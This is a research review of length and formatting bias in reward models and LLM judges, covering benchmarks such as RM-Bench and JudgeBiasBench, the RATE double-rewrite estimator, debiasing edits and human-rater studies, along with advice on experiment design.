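All the answers in RM-Bench came from language models following the researchers' instructions. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from votes on ordinary, unedited Arena answers. They started from a public set of 140,000 Arena battles and kept single-turn English conversations with no code and a clear winner. In each of the 1,000 pairs they selected, the longer answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and has at least as much markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one.

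They tested five reward models on these pairs and on the Hard comparisons from RM-Bench, before and after their own correction. It edits the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score, to weaken the influence of length, formatting, confidence and similar properties. The RM-Bench columns below are averages of the four domain scores, as in the original benchmark:

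| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 to 62.9 | 22.9 to 39.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 44.4 to 53.5 | 36.2 to 43.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 37.8 to 49.0 | 20.3 to 56.1 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 46.9 to 56.5 | 50.7 to 69.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 46.0 to 61.0 | 34.1 to 45.2 |

Liu, Miao and colleagues report higher Hard averages, such as 58.3% instead of 46.9% for the unedited InternLM2-7B, because they weight every prompt equally. A third of the prompts test safety, where reward models do well. In chat, Hard accuracy averaged only 26% before the edit and 45% after it.

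The unedited Skywork V2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 54.9% on Hard. In 2024, Nemotron scored 56.1% with 340 billion. *Patterning in Practice* calls the V2 series state of the art in resistance to length and formatting bias, and attributes this to 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. Better training data seems to have mattered more than model size, at least on this benchmark.

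Yet the same model agreed with the voters in only 22.9% of the Arena pairs. InternLM2-7B agreed in 50.7%, although its Hard accuracy in chat was much lower (19% against 32%). Arena voters may have chosen the shorter answer for reasons other than correctness, such as tone or relevance to the question. The answers probably also differ less in length than in RM-Bench chat, where the longer answer has about nine or ten times as many tokens. A reward model might resist one kind of difference better than the other.

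A low score on Arena-StyleConflict is good evidence that a reward model prefers length or formatting, but a high score can come from a preference for brevity, which is a serious limitation in a measure of quality. Suppose that in 100 battles where one answer is longer, voters choose the longer one 60 times. The test keeps only the other 40. A reward model that always prefers the shorter answer gets a perfect score on those 40, although it agrees with voters in only 40% of all the battles. Some of the 40 votes may also be careless. Testing the model on the 60 discarded battles too would help to distinguish a preference for brevity from good judgment, as Easy accuracy does in RM-Bench.

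Neither column in the table includes cases where the richer answer should win, which makes it harder to tell whether the edit went too far. The researchers did limit how much accuracy each edit could lose on ordinary preference pairs. They also trained each of two small chat models with the original and the edited RM-Mistral-7B. Qwen3-4B wrote 274 words per answer before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of these answers at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 318 words per answer after training with the original reward model and 291 with the edited one, at almost the same quality.

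These results are more convincing than higher Hard accuracy because they show the effect on the answers users would read. They still depend on how one judge rates quality.

### Turning correct judgments into wrong ones

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces JudgeBiasBench, which starts from pairs of answers that people have already compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, weakening a feature such as length or attractive formatting in the preferred one and adding it to the other. The benchmark measures how many of a reward model's correct judgments become wrong after the rewrite. This separates bias from lack of knowledge better than RM-Bench does, because a pair counts only if the reward model judged the original pair correctly.

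To catch rewrites that changed which answer was better, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the new versions and kept only the pairs where its choice matched the original human choice. Of 500 pairs for each feature, 291 remained for length and 304 for formatting. This filter removes some bad rewrites, but it also removes pairs where the added length or formatting led Gemini to pick the other answer, or where its choice would have differed from the person's even before the rewrite. So the remaining pairs may be easier than typical ones.

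| Reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 21.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.3% | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
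| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 80.3% | 30.8% | 40.4% |

The accuracies on the original pairs, averaged over the pairs for nine kinds of bias, are within four points of each other, but the flip rates differ by a factor of two or three. Someone comparing only accuracy would see no difference between the Instruct model and the Llama-based Skywork V2 model, although added length misled one of them more than twice as often as the other.

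The V2 models again do best, and formatting flips fewer than half as many of their judgments as the older Skywork model's. Still, about one in five correct judgments became wrong when the worse answer got better formatting and the better answer lost some of its formatting.

These flips may not all be due to bias. Any rewriting changes some close judgments, and the flip rate excludes those that change from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the LLM judges in the same study, 384 judgments changed from right to wrong across all twelve kinds of bias, and 291 changed from wrong to right. Its flip rate was 10.2%, but its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

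## Measuring the effect of one style feature by rewriting answers

Counting flipped judgments shows that style can mislead an evaluator, but not how much one feature adds to a score. To measure that, a researcher rewrites many answers so that only that feature changes, scores both versions of each, and averages the differences. If the evaluator only picks winners, the researcher instead measures how often it picks the version with the feature, which should be half the time if the feature has no effect.

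### Comparing answers as found

Comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers is easier than rewriting answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive estimator. Suppose a reward model gives long answers 6 points on average and short ones 4.5. The 1.5-point gap also includes the effect of anything else that long answers tend to have, such as careful spelling or more examples. The associations between style and winning in the French votes have the same weakness.

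Reber and colleagues want to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the average change in score if every answer went from short to long and otherwise stayed the same. Nobody has pairs of answers that differ only in length, so they ask a language model to make approximate ones, with an instruction like "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else."

### What else the rewriter changes

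The rewriter changes other things anyway. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is supposed to be changing.

Reber and colleagues tested how much this matters with a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great to see some", then rewrote that version to start with "It was great" again. Neither rewrite had typos, and the reward model scored both −5.6, compared with −7.6 for the original.

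Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos are probably why the score is lower. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

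### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, therefore never compares a rewrite with an original. Let R be the score, y the original answer, and long( ) and short( ) the two rewriting instructions. The effect of length for one answer is

R(long(y)) − R(short(long(y))) if the original was short

R(long(short(y))) − R(short(y)) if the original was long

The estimate is the average over all answers. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for originally short and originally long answers, because lengthening a short answer may not have the same effect as shortening a long one.

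The method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of length. If the rewriter also corrects typos, for example, both versions get the same average benefit, and the subtraction removes it. The first assumption fails if, say, the rewriter adds headers when it lengthens an answer and deletes them when it shortens one. The estimate for length would then include the effect of headers.

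Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The scores come from the reward model ArmoRM and are multiplied by 100,000 here:

| Original answer | Original | One rewrite | Two rewrites | Long minus short, single-rewrite method | Long minus short, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: game controls | 11,672 | 15,462 | 14,736 | 3,790 | 726 |
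| Short: solid-state drives | 13,385 | 17,354 | 16,327 | 3,969 | 1,027 |
| Short: aluminium foil | 7,861 | 9,543 | 10,411 | 1,682 | −868 |
| Short: communism | 10,642 | 12,827 | 12,078 | 2,185 | 749 |
| Long: baseball and cricket | 14,019 | 13,259 | 12,511 | 760 | −748 |
| Long: gravity | 7,939 | 7,770 | 8,309 | 169 | 539 |
| Long: the website Digg | 13,708 | 11,329 | 10,987 | 2,379 | −342 |
| Long: bombing a hurricane | 13,520 | 13,426 | 13,970 | 94 | 544 |
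| Average | | | | 1,879 | 203 |

For the answer about solid-state drives, the single-rewrite method subtracts the original's value from the longer version's, 17,354 − 13,385 = 3,969. RATE instead subtracts the value of the version that GPT-4o has shortened again, 17,354 − 16,327 = 1,027. Over all eight answers, the naive estimate is about 1,400, the single-rewrite estimate is 1,879 and the RATE estimate is 203. With so few answers, the 95% interval for RATE is wide, from about −400 to 800, so the true effect could be zero.

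On the full datasets, the naive estimates for length were also much larger than RATE's for several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger for complexity and helpfulness too, but smaller for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. They also examined a reward model that its developers had retrained to reduce several biases, including length bias. The retraining had helped less by RATE's estimate than by the naive one.

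The claim about length bias may be overstated, because the second rewrite doesn't always restore the original length. The original answer about solid-state drives lists only "Smaller form factors available". The second rewrite should be just as short, but it still says that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. RATE then compares a long answer with a medium-length one, which would give a smaller effect even if the reward model favored length as much as the naive estimate implies. Dividing each difference in score by the difference in tokens would make the methods easier to compare.

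### Bold, lists, emoji and links

Formatting is easier to change cleanly than length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had seven chat models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, picked out answers that contained a certain kind of formatting, and removed it. This gave them 200 pairs for each kind. The entries below are the percentage of pairs in which the evaluator chose the original, counting ties as half:

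| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

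With 200 pairs, results between about 43% and 57% are compatible with no preference. Six of the seven evaluators preferred bold, but they disagreed about emoji. A correction that lowers the score of every answer with emoji would improve Skywork-Critic but make FsfairX worse.

Reber and colleagues examined OffsetBias, a retrained version of the reward model FsfairX. The retraining reduced the preference for bold but increased that for lists from 68.5% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues point out that OffsetBias's training data didn't address formatting explicitly.

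These pairs compare an original with an edited version, so damage from the editing can look like a preference for formatting. This is unlikely for bold, because removing the asterisks leaves every word in place. But a list may read badly without its markers, and removing a link also removes a source the reader could have checked.

A small effect can also produce a high percentage. When two answers have the same content, a tiny bonus for bold is enough to decide every pair, so ArmoRM's 98% could come from a bonus that would rarely change which of two answers of different quality wins. Comparing the average score difference due to bold with the usual gap between good and bad answers would show how much the bonus matters. Even a tiny bonus could still decide which of many similar candidates make a shortlist. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, in which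 LLM judges assess the same research ideas written in different styles.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a reward model easily learns such a preference. They removed every answer with bold text from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the bold answer in 57.5% of the test pairs. Then they added pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had bold text. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 88%. Adding the same proportion of pairs for lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

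### Newer reward models and padding

For the school mathematics test in *One Bias After Another*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, then rewrote the correct ones to be much more verbose. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before the rewrite and 477 after it, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. The entries are the percentage of pairs in which the reward model chose the correct solution:

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
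|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 | 56.2 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and did well only when the correct solution was longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, and *One Bias After Another* concludes that this can overcorrect. The Skywork V2 models did well on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and in JudgeBiasBench, but a bias against longer answers can improve the results on both.

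Some of the drop may occur because the verbose solutions are worse. A small model wrote them, and it could have rambled or made mistakes in the added steps. The test also compares solutions rewritten once with solutions that were never rewritten, which is the weakness RATE corrects. Having the same model shorten the verbose solutions, then testing the shortened versions, would show how much the rewriting itself contributed to the drop.

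A correlation between a model's scores and answer length can be misleading evidence that the model prefers long answers. The Llama-based Skywork model's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, but it preferred correct mathematics solutions less often when they were lengthened without changing the mathematics. The model may treat length differently in the two datasets, which cover different tasks, but the longer answers in RewardBench 2 may also have been better.

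To reduce the bias, *One Bias After Another* finds the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of verbose and concise solutions and removes that component before scoring. This raised the last model in the table from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose solutions, with almost no change on concise ones. But DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6% on verbose solutions, because its scores had depended on length and did not otherwise separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

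### What people choose when the content stays the same

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed the same pairs of rewritten answers to models and people. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then used RATE's double rewriting to produce a longer and a shorter version of each answer. They also made pairs that differed in structure, such as list formatting. For each feature, they recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and three of them judged each pair.

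The four reward models tested chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average. But most human raters chose the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority (33.7%). People and reward models both preferred the more structured version roughly nine times in ten.

The preference for shorter answers can be consistent with the votes on chatbot arenas, where longer answers tend to win, if people dislike padding but like information. GPT-4o had instructions to add length and change nothing else, so the longer versions should contain mostly padding. Longer answers in an arena often contain more information.

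People's preferences about length were also weak. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters chose the same version in only 14 of the 89 pairs, no more often than by chance. For structure, all three agreed in 40 of 95 pairs. The 33.7% therefore probably reflects a mild preference that varies from person to person.

The result for structure also needs caution. The appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing structure should be. This is probably a printing error, since raters would be unlikely to have preferred one version so strongly if both had the same structure. But "more structured" can also mean that GPT-4o put the points in a better order, which changes the content as much as the formatting.

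Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on 1,000 examples in which the rejected answer had been padded. After retraining, the models chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval of 1 to 30. Their disagreement with people fell by only 3 points, with a 95% interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. They still chose the longer version about 45% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

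### Long answers with deliberate mistakes

Wu and Aji tested how people weigh length against accuracy. They selected 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. The answers were of six kinds: correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor factual errors, with several major ones, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each kind at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. For a question about coping with stress, an answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers read every answer and corrected those that didn't follow the instructions.

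Comparing every pair of answers in both orders takes 5,280 comparisons. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all of them, and twenty experts with master's degrees judged 200. Wu and Aji computed a rating for each of the twelve kinds. The average losses from brevity and from major errors were:

| Judges | Points lost by 50 words instead of 100 | Points lost by several major errors |
|---|---|---|
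| Crowd workers | 93 | 50 |
| Experts | 154 | 234 |
| GPT-4 | 316 | 504 |
| Claude-1 | 259 | 306 |

Among crowd workers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating almost twice as much as adding several major errors. They rated long answers with major errors at 1025 and short correct answers at 970. Careless clicking would shrink both drops, so it doesn't explain why the drop for length is larger. The experts' numbers are less certain, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

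GPT-4 wrote the long and short answers separately, so they aren't rewrite pairs. A 50-word answer has room for fewer ways of coping with stress, and a reader may reasonably want more of them, so the first column measures length and coverage together. Choosing long answers with major errors over short correct ones is harder to justify, though crowd workers may not have noticed the errors.

Asking a narrower question reduced GPT-4's preference for length. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers only 42 points below long correct ones, compared with 386 before. It also rated short correct answers above long answers with several minor errors, reversing its earlier order. The crowd workers didn't improve. Even when judging accuracy, they rated short correct answers (963) barely above short answers with major errors (955).

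### An experiment on formatting with voters

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs to test structure, and *Judging the Judges* showed people 30 markdown pairs. With 100 verdicts, an experiment can reliably detect only preferences of about 64% or stronger. Smaller effects matter on a leaderboard, where winning 52% of battles instead of 50% raises a model's rating by 14 points.

The number of votes needed to distinguish 52% from 50% is roughly

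(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Ties don't show which version people prefer, so if a fifth of the votes are ties, the total rises to about 6,100. Votes from the same person also tend to be alike, so if each person votes ten times and their votes have a correlation of 0.05, the total rises by another 45%, to nearly 9,000. Arena has collected far more votes than this. Detecting the 3 points associated with one standard deviation of bold in Arena's regression would take almost 90,000 votes, even without ties or repeat voters.

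An arena could run the experiment during ordinary battles. When both models use markdown, the site would choose one answer at random and remove its formatting before the voter sees it. The two answers would still differ in content, but the better one would keep its markdown half the time, so the share of votes for formatted answers would give the causal effect of formatting. This design would also avoid showing voters the same text with and without formatting. That comparison makes the formatting unusually noticeable, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that isolating a feature this way influenced their raters.

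Rewriting answers to change only their formatting would show whether voters prefer formatted answers, but not whether that preference is justified. Including questions with known answers would show whether voters choose wrong answers more often when those answers have formatting. Asking voters afterwards to find a particular fact in the answer would show whether the formatting helped them read it.

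### Checking a rewrite pair

Someone has to compare the facts in the two versions, including numbers, warnings and qualifications, which are easy to lose when a text is shortened. Reber and colleagues found that when an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they had to tell it not to.

To test markup alone, the researcher should keep the visible words identical. A program can remove bold without a language model. Lists are harder because removing the markers can leave fragments that need connecting words, but the two versions should still be about equally long. In RM-Bench's safety answers, removing markdown cut the length by more than half. To test length, the researcher should keep the share of text in lists and bold about the same and report how many tokens the rewrite added.

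A judge that sees both versions may favour one because of its position. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned towards the first answer, while the experts leaned towards the second. Showing each pair in both orders, or in random order, keeps this bias from being mistaken for an effect of style. Reward models that score each answer separately don't have this problem.

The researcher also has to decide whether evaluators see formatted text or raw markdown. People may dislike the clutter of raw asterisks, but an LLM judge usually receives the raw markdown. Human evaluators should see the text as a chat website would display it if the goal is to predict how users will vote. Testing whether a person and a judge respond to the same thing requires giving both the same version, for example an image of the answer.

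Finally, the researcher can compare the original answers' scores with those of the versions rewritten twice, which should have the original style again. In the eight examples from Reber and colleagues, the short answers gained about 2,500 points on average after two rewrites, and the long ones lost about 850. Both shifts are much larger than the estimated effect of length (203 points), so the rewriter must have either changed much more than it was supposed to or failed to restore the original length.
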